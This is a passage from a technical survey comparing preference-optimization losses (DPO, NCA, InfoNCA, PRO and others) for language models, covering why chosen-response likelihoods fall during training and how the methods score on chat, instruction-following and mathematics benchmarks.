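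All these NCA curves come from models in the Mistral family. More recently, Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, used DPO to train Qwen3-8B on pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. Late in the run, the chosen reward stopped growing while the rejected reward fell sharply.

### Similar responses and shared weights

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, training with many examples or long responses, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues ruled out most of these causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The chosen token still lost probability in every run. The table shows the largest drop in each run, averaged over ten runs.

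| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |

They call displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, as in the first row, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They saw similar results in models without prior supervised fine-tuning, and also when training with IPO, another loss that depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities.

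Their explanation starts from how a language model scores the next token, which is by taking the inner product of a hidden vector representing the text so far and a vector for that token. When each response in a pair is a single token, a DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two token vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder can point toward a token with the opposite meaning.

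A model with one adjustable number is enough to reproduce this. Suppose it answers "No", "Never" or "Yes", and that the three words lie at −1, −2 and +1 on a scale from negative to positive. Training can change only a number δ, and the model adds δ times each word's position to that word's score before the softmax. Raising δ by 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so "No" gains on "Never" as the preference requires. But the score of "Yes" rises by 1, so "Yes" gains on both. With β = 1, the two losses lead to these policies:

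| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DPO, when its loss reaches 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Pairwise NCA, at its lowest loss | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

NCA stops the decline early, at δ ≈ 0.74, but doesn't prevent it. The resting points calculated for NCA assume that each response's probability can move independently, but here one number controls all three. NCA's initial gradient is half of DPO's and points in the same direction, and NCA counteracts the decline only after the chosen response's probability has started to fall. A real network has billions of weights and can change these probabilities much more independently than this model can. That may be why the measured chosen rewards stay positive under NCA, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

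For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors over all token positions of the chosen response, and $h^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle h^+,h^-\rangle-\|h^+\|^2 ,$$

and pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as if training could set each one freely, which is a simplification. Even so, the score correctly identified the pairs in UltraFeedback that contributed most to displacement, whereas other similarity measures did not.

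Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent as probability moved from the chosen refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores before training prevented this. They didn't test NCA, and their main analysis doesn't cover it because it is limited to losses that depend on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities.

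### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland trace the decline to the softmax instead. Lowering the log-probability of one token raises the scores of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and less likely ones can lose probability even though their scores rise. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and we want the second and reject the fourth. A gradient step of size 1 that only pushes down the fourth token changes the probabilities to 0.82, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01, so the wanted token loses a third of its probability.

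DPO also pushes the chosen response's probability up. When the chosen and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position, pushing one up and the other down has opposite effects on the remaining tokens, and these effects cancel. They no longer cancel after the two responses diverge, because the later tokens then follow different text. Pushing down the rejected response's later tokens can still affect the chosen response through shared weights.

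*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, links squeezing to "easy" rejected responses. DPO's loss is small on pairs containing these responses, but the gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability can remain too large. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same kind of analysis to reinforcement learning, with a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update.

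NCA should reduce squeezing because it pushes a rejected response down less the further that response has already fallen. If the implicit rewards are −3 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one, DPO pushes the rejected response down with strength 0.27, because the margin is only 1, while NCA pushes it down with strength 0.009.

### Likelihood underdetermination and PRO

Guo and colleagues suggest that good responses lose probability because the DPO loss, like InfoNCA's, leaves a free constant in the implicit rewards. They call this likelihood underdetermination.

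They prove that DPO would not have this weakness if it could compare all possible responses. Let $q$ be the distribution of the responses in the data, and let $s(y)$ be the average probability that $y$ beats another response, minus ½. Averaged over all pairs from $q$, the DPO loss has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim q}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(r_\theta(y_1)-r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big],$$

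where $\mathcal{B}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The first term raises the likelihood of responses that usually win and lowers that of responses that usually lose. The second term pulls all implicit rewards toward the same value. If $q$ covers every possible response, the second term is zero only when the policy equals the reference model.

When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses gain it and their implicit rewards rise. With full coverage, the second term penalizes the resulting difference in implicit rewards. In an actual DPO run, the second term covers only the labeled pair, so it doesn't penalize a shared decline.

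The second term needs no preference labels, so it can include responses that nobody has compared. Guo and colleagues show that when it covers all of them, every response outside the data has the same ratio of policy to reference probability, $C$, at the optimum, if one exists. Responses with a positive $s$ have a higher ratio than $C$, and those with a negative $s$ have a lower one. For real prompts, the labeled responses have so little probability that $C$ should be close to 1, so the chosen response should become more likely than before training.

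No program can list every possible response. Their method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), combines all unlabeled ones into a single "hyper response" $H$, whose probability is 1 minus that of the labeled responses. For a pair, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\tfrac12\sum_{y\in\{w,l\}}\big[\log\sigma(r_y-r_H)+\log\sigma(r_H-r_y)\big].$$

The version in their appendix lacks the minus signs. Since $H$ contains almost all the probability before and after training, its implicit reward is nearly zero. Guo and colleagues set it to exactly zero in their experiments. PRO then amounts to DPO plus a term that pulls each implicit reward back toward zero.

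The forces balance when the chosen response has an implicit reward of about 0.76 and the rejected one has −0.76. Pairwise NCA is derived differently and has almost the same target for the chosen response, 0.69, but it has no lower limit for the rejected one. In the four-response example, where $H$ is small enough to matter, PRO's optimum gives A 72 percent, B 20 percent, and C and D together 8 percent. At NCA's optimum, C and D have 20 percent, twice as much as before training.

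### Response length on Pythia-6.9B

To see whether displacement harms the output, Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with β = 0.1 for every method. During training they tracked the average response length and the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. They treat growing length as a sign that the policy is exploiting the training objective instead of improving.

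Under DPO, responses became much longer and the win rate fell a lot. Under PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their first measured values. KTO trains on each response separately, so Guo and colleagues expected it to be stable too, but its average length grew from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate fell by 6.64 percent. In a second comparison over several values of β, NCA and KTO had clearly higher win rates than DPO and more reasonable lengths.

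Guo and colleagues suspect that the shape of KTO's loss causes its problem. KTO uses the sigmoid itself, which is flat at both ends, while NCA uses its logarithm, which is flat only at the upper end. At an input of −6, the slope of the sigmoid is 0.002 and that of its logarithm is 0.998. So if earlier updates have made a chosen response very unlikely, KTO barely pushes its probability back up, while NCA pushes with nearly full strength. They didn't test this explanation separately, but the result does show that judging each response on its own isn't enough to keep a run stable.

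Longer responses are only indirect evidence of displacement, since raters' preference for longer answers can also teach a policy to write more. The reward curves on UltraFeedback are more direct evidence.

Underdetermination explains why DPO allows the likelihoods to fall together, but not why they fall rather than rise. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall to forgetting, because a fine-tuned model starts with high probabilities for sensible responses and updates on other examples tend to lower them. Embedding similarity and squeezing are more specific explanations of how this happens. The experiments support both kinds of explanation, because Razin and colleagues prevented the harm by changing the data while still using the DPO loss, and NCA and PRO kept the chosen rewards positive on the same data by using a different loss.

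### Whether a higher chosen likelihood is better

In the second outcome of the four-response example, the chosen response loses half its probability, but the expected reward rises from 5.85 to 6.85. A decline is harmless if the probability moves to other good responses. Such a shift is more likely in open-ended chat, where many answers are acceptable, than in mathematics, where most alternatives to a correct solution are wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend NCA for mathematics and coding and suggest that DPO may suit general instruction-following better.

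Training can also keep a policy too close to the chosen responses. Chen and colleagues publish four examples in which the NCA model's answer resembles the chosen response more closely than the DPO model's. One prompt asks how often the word "a" occurs in "a green double decker bus sitting on top of a parking lot". The correct answer is 2, but the chosen response gives 3 and was scored 9 out of 10. The NCA model reproduces this error, while the DPO model gives a worse answer, 11.

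Lin and Han show more systematically that raising the chosen likelihood can go too far. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B with as few edits as possible, which gave 4,000 pairs of similar texts. They then trained the model with several losses:

| Training loss | Mathematics | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 50.5 | 80.0 |
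| $-\log\sigma(r_w)$ | 45.3 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$ | 51.5 | 85.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the likelihood of the chosen responses throughout training, but the model became worse at following instructions. The loss in the third row stops raising a chosen response's likelihood once it is much higher than under the reference model. This preserved instruction-following but didn't improve mathematics. Lin and Han attribute the lack of improvement in mathematics to a "pull-up" effect, in which training only on the correct solution also makes the incorrect one more likely because the two share most of their text.

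The loss in the last row did best on both measures. It resembles pairwise NCA, but it doesn't push down the chosen response and pushes down the rejected one twice as hard. A variant that let the chosen reward rise further gained 0.6 points in mathematics and lost 1.0 in instruction-following. These results support separately raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one, with a limit on how far the policy can move.

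Separate targets may also help a model tell right from wrong more clearly, which could explain some of NCA's advantage in reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also trained a reward model, and its result on reasoning comparisons rose from 77.5 to 87.0 when they added terms that pushed the scores of correct solutions up and those of incorrect ones down. A reward model has no response probabilities to lose, so this improvement can't have come from preserving them.

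### Adding a supervised term, and DPO-Positive

Developers who want to keep DPO can add a supervised fine-tuning term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$, to its loss. DPO-Positive instead subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss whenever the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\big).$$

In the four-response example with λ = 1, the supervised version has a loss of 1.95 for each of the first two outcomes and 0.85 for the wanted one. The corresponding losses for DPO-Positive are 0.59 and 0.34. Both remedies give the wanted outcome a lower loss, but like NCA they don't distinguish between the other two.

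They differ in when they act. The table gives the direct upward push on the chosen response for three combinations of implicit rewards, with β and λ equal to 1. PRO's hyper response has a reward of zero.

| Loss | Chosen −3, rejected −8 | Chosen −3, rejected −30 | Chosen +2, rejected −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DPO with supervised term | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
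| Pairwise NCA | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.32 |
| PRO | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.37 |

The supervised term pushes up the chosen response's probability with the same strength however likely the response already is, so it risks the overtraining that Lin and Han observed. DPO-Positive pushes only when that probability is below the reference level, and the push vanishes if the rejected response's probability has fallen far enough, although a larger λ delays this. NCA and PRO raise the chosen response's probability when it has fallen, whether or not the rejected response's has fallen far, and lower it once it has risen too far.

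Direct evidence on these remedies is limited. Razin and colleagues show in theory that a supervised term reduces displacement, but in their refusal experiment it worked less well than removing similar pairs. Lin and Han compared DPO plus a supervised term with their own method, which uses separate terms for the two responses. Their method scored higher on all five benchmarks, by 4.1 points on a board-game task, 2.6 on instruction-following, and 0.4 to 1.4 on three mathematics competitions. The mathematics leads are about as large as the variation in scores between sampling runs.

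Chen and colleagues compared NCA with DPO, IPO and KTO, but not with DPO-Positive or DPO plus a supervised term. Their results don't show whether NCA is better than these simpler changes to DPO at keeping the likelihood of chosen responses from falling.

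## Results on chat and instruction following

In early 2024, Chen and colleagues tested InfoNCA and NCA on chat by training adapters for Mistral 7B for one pass over UltraFeedback. Both losses used all four scored responses per prompt, while KTO, IPO and ordinary DPO used only the best response and one of the other three, picked at random.

The researchers scored the models on MT-bench and on the original AlpacaEval, which gives the percentage of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's. Human raters also compared several models with the DPO model on the MT-bench prompts.

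| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
| KTO | 7.12 | 91.93 | – |
| IPO | 7.45 | 90.62 | – |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response paired with each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.31 | 59.4 |

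InfoNCA has the highest score on both benchmarks, and NCA has the highest human win rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on scores outperforms training on preferences, but some results weaken that conclusion. NCA's AlpacaEval score is slightly below DPO's, and its MT-bench score is only 0.07 above IPO's. Human raters also favored the three-pair version of DPO slightly more often than InfoNCA.

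InfoNCA and NCA reached their scores while moving the policy less far from the starting model than DPO did. The KL divergence was 0.53 for DPO, 0.47 for InfoNCA and 0.39 for NCA. In the search over α and β, some DPO runs collapsed or stopped improving once the policy had moved too far, which didn't happen with NCA. For someone who can do only a few runs, NCA's stability may matter more than a small difference in the best score.

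### How much of the lead could be chance

Apart from DPO's own 50 percent, the human win rates correspond to 95, 93, 91 and 77 wins out of 160. MT-bench has 80 conversations with two turns each, so the raters probably gave one judgement per turn. If so, NCA was two judgements ahead of three-pair DPO and four ahead of InfoNCA, which is far too close to rank the three.

If the 160 judgements were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 52 to 67 percent for NCA and 49 to 65 percent for InfoNCA. The uncertainty is somewhat larger, because two turns of the same conversation aren't independent. People probably preferred NCA to DPO, but the evidence that they preferred InfoNCA to DPO is borderline.

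On AlpacaEval, a win rate near 90 percent has a standard error of about one point, so NCA's 0.3-point deficit is negligible, and even InfoNCA's 1.75-point lead could be due to chance.

The original AlpacaEval was also close to its ceiling. GPT-4 scored 93.78 on it and Llama-2-Chat 70B scored 92.66, although their MT-bench scores were much further apart, at 9.18 and 6.86. The original AlpacaEval is therefore of little use for comparing several versions of Mistral 7B.

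GPT-4 wrote the UltraFeedback scores and judged both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose it as the judge so that the evaluation would match the training rewards. This is a fair test of whether a loss optimizes its reward, but it can't show whether people would agree with GPT-4. Human raters sometimes disagreed with it on the MT-bench prompts. GPT-4 scored three-pair DPO lower than ordinary DPO, but the raters preferred the three-pair version 58.1 percent of the time.

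The table labels the DPO baseline "Zephyr-β", the name of the chat model that the Zephyr team released, so its scores may come from that model and not from a run with the same adapters and settings as the other rows. The experiments with fewer responses include a close substitute.

### Two, three and four responses per prompt

Chen and colleagues tested whether the additional responses helped by keeping the best response for each prompt and varying how many of the others they included. The table shows MT-bench scores multiplied by ten so that they can be averaged with AlpacaEval scores.

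| Responses per prompt | InfoNCA, MT-bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | NCA, MT-bench | NCA, AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 90.7 | 73.2 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 73.3 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

The average score rises with each added response, but individual scores do not always rise. InfoNCA's AlpacaEval score drops from 90.7 with two responses to 90.2 with three, then rises to 92.4 with four. For NCA, adding a third response barely improves the MT-bench score, and adding a fourth does not improve the AlpacaEval score. Every score is higher with four responses than with two, though NCA's AlpacaEval score is only 0.4 points higher.

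The first row can substitute for the missing DPO run because InfoNCA with two responses and α = 0.01 is almost exactly DPO. Its scores of 7.38 and 90.7 are close to DPO's 7.34 and 90.60 in the main table, so the baseline is probably fair. InfoNCA's lead over DPO therefore came from the two extra responses, since it had almost no lead with one pair.

Chen and colleagues point out that this goes against a common assumption in preparing preference data, that the best available response sets the limit on what training can achieve. The best response was the same in all three rows, and adding worse ones still helped.

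### Giving DPO all four responses

A simpler way to use the extra responses is to keep the DPO loss and form more pairs. Chen and colleagues tried pairing the best response with each of the other three, and also tried adding up the losses for all six possible pairs.

They attribute the weaker benchmark results of these versions to theory, since InfoNCA and NCA are guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy and DPO on combined pairs isn't. At the default α this explanation doesn't work well for the three-pair version. Let $a_j=e^{r_\theta(x,y_j)-r_\theta(x,y_1)}$, where $y_1$ is the best response. With nearly all the weight on $y_1$, the two losses are

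$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=\log(1+a_2+a_3+a_4),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{three pairs}}=\log\big[(1+a_2)(1+a_3)(1+a_4)\big].$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives the InfoNCA expression plus products such as $a_2a_3$. Both losses keep falling as the gap between the best response and the others grows, and neither depends on the sizes of the scores. Their first gradients point in the same direction. InfoNCA pushes the best response up with strength 0.75 and each of the others down with strength 0.25. The three-pair loss doubles both numbers, but AdamW largely cancels that factor of two.

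InfoNCA and the three-pair loss differ more when the policy favors several wrong responses at once. If all three wrong responses have implicit rewards 2 above that of the best response, the combined downward push on them is 0.96 under InfoNCA and 2.64 under the three-pair loss. This may explain the gap on MT-bench, 7.63 against 7.22, but the gap could also be noise, since each method has only one score.

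Using all six pairs changes the training signal more. The second-best response wins two of its three comparisons, so training first pushes it up, with strength 0.5. InfoNCA at α = 0.01 pushes that response down as hard as it does the worst one. The six-pair version brought no clear benefit, but Chen and colleagues go too far in calling it harmful. Its human win rate was three judgements below even, and its MT-bench score was slightly above DPO's.

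*Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and also found no benefit from using all pairs. Compared with ordinary DPO, using all pairs lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.6 to 14.9 for Mistral and from 16.9 to 16.3 for Llama. InfoNCA also scored below ordinary DPO on both models, which contradicts the 2024 ranking.

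### A different ranking on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval

Guo and colleagues made the most informative later comparison when they introduced PRO, a modification of DPO. They also started from a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and trained it on UltraFeedback for one pass, but they evaluated it on an updated set of benchmarks. IFEval measures instruction following with requests that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, so it needs no judge. ARC contains school science questions and GPQA contains graduate-level ones, while TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

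The table lists two versions of PRO, one trained on pairs, as DPO and NCA were, and the other on single responses labeled desired or undesired.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-bench | IFEval | ARC | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.69 | 4.29 | 4.87 | 2.40 | 51.54 | 42.23 | 29.02 |
| DPO | 18.36 | 19.80 | 5.52 | 19.22 | 61.77 | 43.45 | 32.04 |
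| KTO | 17.39 | 14.60 | 5.98 | 25.69 | 55.38 | 41.00 | 33.04 |
| NCA | 17.21 | 13.43 | 6.03 | 26.43 | 58.62 | 42.35 | 32.14 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.21 | 19.56 | 6.06 | 29.02 | 61.26 | 43.81 | 32.59 |
| PRO, single responses | 20.46 | 21.48 | 6.06 | 30.13 | 59.81 | 42.72 | 32.81 |

NCA beats DPO by half a point on MT-bench and by seven percentage points on IFEval, but loses to it on AlpacaEval 2, ARC and TruthfulQA. The IFEval result is the best evidence for NCA, because the scoring doesn't rely on a model's judgment and the difference is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. NCA answered 143 of the 541 prompts correctly, and DPO answered 104.

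NCA followed instructions better than DPO on requests with a definite right answer. DPO did better on open-ended requests, but most of that advantage came from the length of its answers. These results complicate the advice of Chen and colleagues, who suggested DPO for general instruction following and NCA for tasks such as mathematics.

AlpacaEval 2 reports both a raw and a length-corrected win rate because its judge tends to favor longer answers. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the correction as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win at equal length. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chat Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

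DPO's raw win rate is 6.4 points higher than NCA's, but its length-corrected rate is only 1.2 points higher, which is within the margin of error for 805 questions. NCA's raw rate is well below its corrected one, so its answers were probably shorter than the GPT-4 Turbo baseline's. In *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024), DPO training on UltraFeedback made Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers 9 percent longer, and its raw win rate rose from 15.4 to 16.9 while its corrected rate fell from 19.7 to 18.8.

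The original AlpacaEval did not correct for response length, so some of the differences in the 2024 table, including InfoNCA's lead and NCA's low score, may reflect how much the models wrote.

PRO matched or exceeded NCA on every benchmark in the table, whichever version Guo and colleagues used. They tried a range of β values for each method and reported its best results. This is fairer than using one β for every method, but the scores in a row may come from different models. They also chose β using the benchmarks themselves, so all the trained models probably look a little better than they would on new questions.

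MT-bench scores can't be compared between the two papers. The starting model scored 6.45 in the 2024 paper and 4.87 in the 2025 paper, probably because the judge or the evaluation settings differed. The ranking of methods also changed, with KTO scoring below DPO in 2024 and above it in 2025. NCA beat DPO in both papers, by 0.18 in 2024 and 0.51 in 2025.

### Four scored responses instead of two

Guo and colleagues also repeated the test of additional responses with the scores themselves as training data. They compared using the best response and one random other with using all four. The average in the last column also includes a mathematics benchmark, on which no model scored above 1.2 percent.

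| Loss | Responses | IFEval | TruthfulQA | ARC | GPQA | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 2 | 27.73 | 43.45 | 59.39 | 31.70 | 63.70 | 37.79 |
| NCA | 4 | 28.96 | 45.78 | 59.61 | 32.14 | 62.88 | 38.41 |
| PRO | 2 | 29.31 | 45.90 | 59.47 | 30.80 | 62.87 | 38.24 |
| PRO | 4 | 29.43 | 49.45 | 59.47 | 32.81 | 62.36 | 39.11 |

Both methods improved on average, mostly because of TruthfulQA, where NCA gained 2.3 points and PRO 3.6. The other changes were tiny. NCA's gain on GPQA was two questions out of 448, and both methods lost a little on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday situation. The result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that more responses help somewhat. It isn't a direct replication, because Guo and colleagues didn't run AlpacaEval 2 or MT-bench on these models.

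The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much the sizes of the scores help. NCA averaged 37.27 when trained on a preference between two responses and 37.79 when trained on two scored responses. Guo and colleagues picked the pairs by the same rule in both cases. Unless other settings differed, the scores added about half a point, and going from two responses to four added about as much again.

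Unlike NCA, PRO can train on single responses labeled only as desired or undesired. As a hard test, Guo and colleagues removed 99 percent of the desired responses from Anthropic's dialogue dataset and trained Pythia-6.9B on the rest. With the settings that had worked best on the full data, PRO won only 5.6 percent of comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses and KTO won 22.6 percent. Both models repeated meaningless tokens. Making PRO's pull toward the reference model seven times stronger raised its win rate to 57.2 percent, above the 53.4 percent it reached when trained on the full dataset.

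### InfoNCA without a reference model

One version of InfoNCA has done better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) removed the reference model from the loss. They trained two base models on UltraFeedback's existing scored responses, and two instruction-tuned models on their own scored responses to UltraFeedback's prompts. The table gives length-corrected win rates.

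| Training | Mistral 7B base | Llama-3-8B base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
| InfoNCA without reference model | 20.4 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 42.8 |

This looks like the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found, since InfoNCA's MT-bench score fell to 4.65 when they removed the reference model. Length normalization may explain the difference. REFA uses the average log-probability per token, which removes most of the built-in penalty on long responses, while Chen and colleagues used the sum.

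InfoNCA's gain over DPO probably has little to do with comparing several responses. SimPO, which also drops the reference model and averages over tokens, did slightly better on three of the four models despite training on single pairs. Gupta and colleagues describe InfoNCA's answers as potentially verbose, which would help it on any benchmark without a length correction.

The DPO baseline can also vary between runs. The DPO scores for the base models, 15.1 for Mistral and 18.2 for Llama, come from an earlier study of SimPO. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, the same team reports 16.6 for Mistral and 16.9 for Llama. The two DPO runs used nearly the same recipe, yet their scores differ by 1.3 to 1.5 points, which is about as large as InfoNCA's deficit in that paper.

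### Few recent comparisons, and judges that disagree

There is little evidence on chat from 2025 or 2026 beyond the work of Guo and colleagues. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compares its method with nine others on UltraFeedback, including DPO, KTO, IPO and SimPO, but not InfoNCA or NCA. Wu and colleagues use NCA throughout their 2026 paper, but they apply it to mathematics. The chat results all come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters released in 2023 or 2024, so it is unknown how either loss would affect a current chat model.

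Even the established results depend on the judge. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated models that the SimPO team had trained from Llama-3-8B with various preference losses, using Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions with answers graded by a model. In earlier results, the starting model scored 3.3 and the preference-trained models scored between 5.8 and 23.4. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, every preference-trained model it tested scored below the starting model on both the old and new versions of the questions.

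The paper therefore uses AlpacaEval 2 and MT-bench as its main evaluations, where preference training still appears to help. This keeps its results comparable with earlier work but doesn't settle which judge is right. If a newer judge can reverse the ranking of trained and untrained models, a lead of one or two points for InfoNCA or NCA on such a benchmark is weak evidence. IFEval avoids this problem, but it covers only instructions that a program can check.

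## Results on mathematics, coding and other reasoning

Chen and colleagues recommend NCA over DPO mainly for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding. They base this on a 2024 experiment with UltraInteract, a dataset that pairs correct and incorrect solutions without numerical scores. InfoNCA and DPO are the same loss on such pairs, so the experiment compares pairwise NCA with both.

### The UltraInteract experiment of 2024

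Yuan and colleagues built UltraInteract from 12 collections of mathematics, coding and logic problems, keeping problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve. A model writes a solution, a Python interpreter runs any code, and GPT-4 critiques wrong attempts. The model then tries again, for up to five turns. At each turn, the dataset pairs a correct attempt with an incorrect one. The correct answers come from the source collections, so the labels don't depend on a grader's preferences. About 52 percent of the 220,000 pairs are mathematics and 44 percent are coding.

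Chen and colleagues trained two models on these pairs and on 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. One was the supervised Mistral 7B model from their chat experiments. The other was Mixtral-8×7B, a larger model with eight expert networks per layer, which they first fine-tuned on UltraInteract's correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Benchmark | Mistral 7B, start | DPO | NCA | Mixtral-8×7B, start | DPO | NCA |
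|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode (contest programming) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus (altered school word problems) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
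| TheoremQA (university level) | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| SVAMP (easy arithmetic) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv (easy arithmetic) | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average of all eight | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| Average without SVAMP and ASDiv | 22.3 | 20.7 | 24.3 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 48.3 |

On Mistral 7B, NCA's ten-point average lead over DPO comes mostly from SVAMP and ASDiv, which test easy arithmetic. Without them, the lead shrinks to 3.7 points, nearly all of it from GSM-Plus, where DPO lost more than half of its score. On the remaining five benchmarks, DPO averages 22.4 and NCA 22.7, with NCA better on competition mathematics and DPO better on short Python functions.

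The 7B result also lacks an important comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions. The starting model had learned to chat but had little training in reasoning, as its score of 5.8 on MATH suggests. NCA raises the likelihood of correct solutions, so part of the gain could come from imitating them or from learning how to lay out an answer. Supervised fine-tuning would teach both more directly. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraInteract's correct solutions and some general chat data, and their model averages 51.4 on these eight benchmarks, far above NCA's 35.7.

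The Mixtral run is better evidence because that model had already been through supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. NCA raised its average score by 1.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 6.2. Without the easy arithmetic, NCA still leads DPO by 5.3 points. The DPO-trained model solved 22 fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems than the starting model. Each score comes from one training run, so NCA's small improvement is much less certain than DPO's larger decline.

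Both losses used β = 0.1, although β limits the policy's movement differently in each, and DPO was more sensitive to its settings in the chat experiments. The UltraInteract runs therefore show that DPO can damage a reasoning model at a common setting, but a search over β might have reduced the damage.

### Eurus

Yuan and colleagues compared DPO, KTO and NCA more fully using Eurus, a family of reasoning models that they built from Mistral 7B and CodeLlama 70B. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on 287,000 correct solutions mixed with chat data, then applied one of the three methods to the preference pairs. They evaluated the models on 12 tests. The table gives the average scores by subject.

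| Tests | 7B start | 7B DPO | 7B KTO | 7B NCA | 70B start | 70B KTO | 70B NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (5 tests) | 54.2 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 63.4 |
| Coding (3) | 44.9 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 61.5 |
| Mixed reasoning (1) | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 64.3 | 79.9 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| Instruction following (1) | 44.0 | 42.5 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 49.2 |
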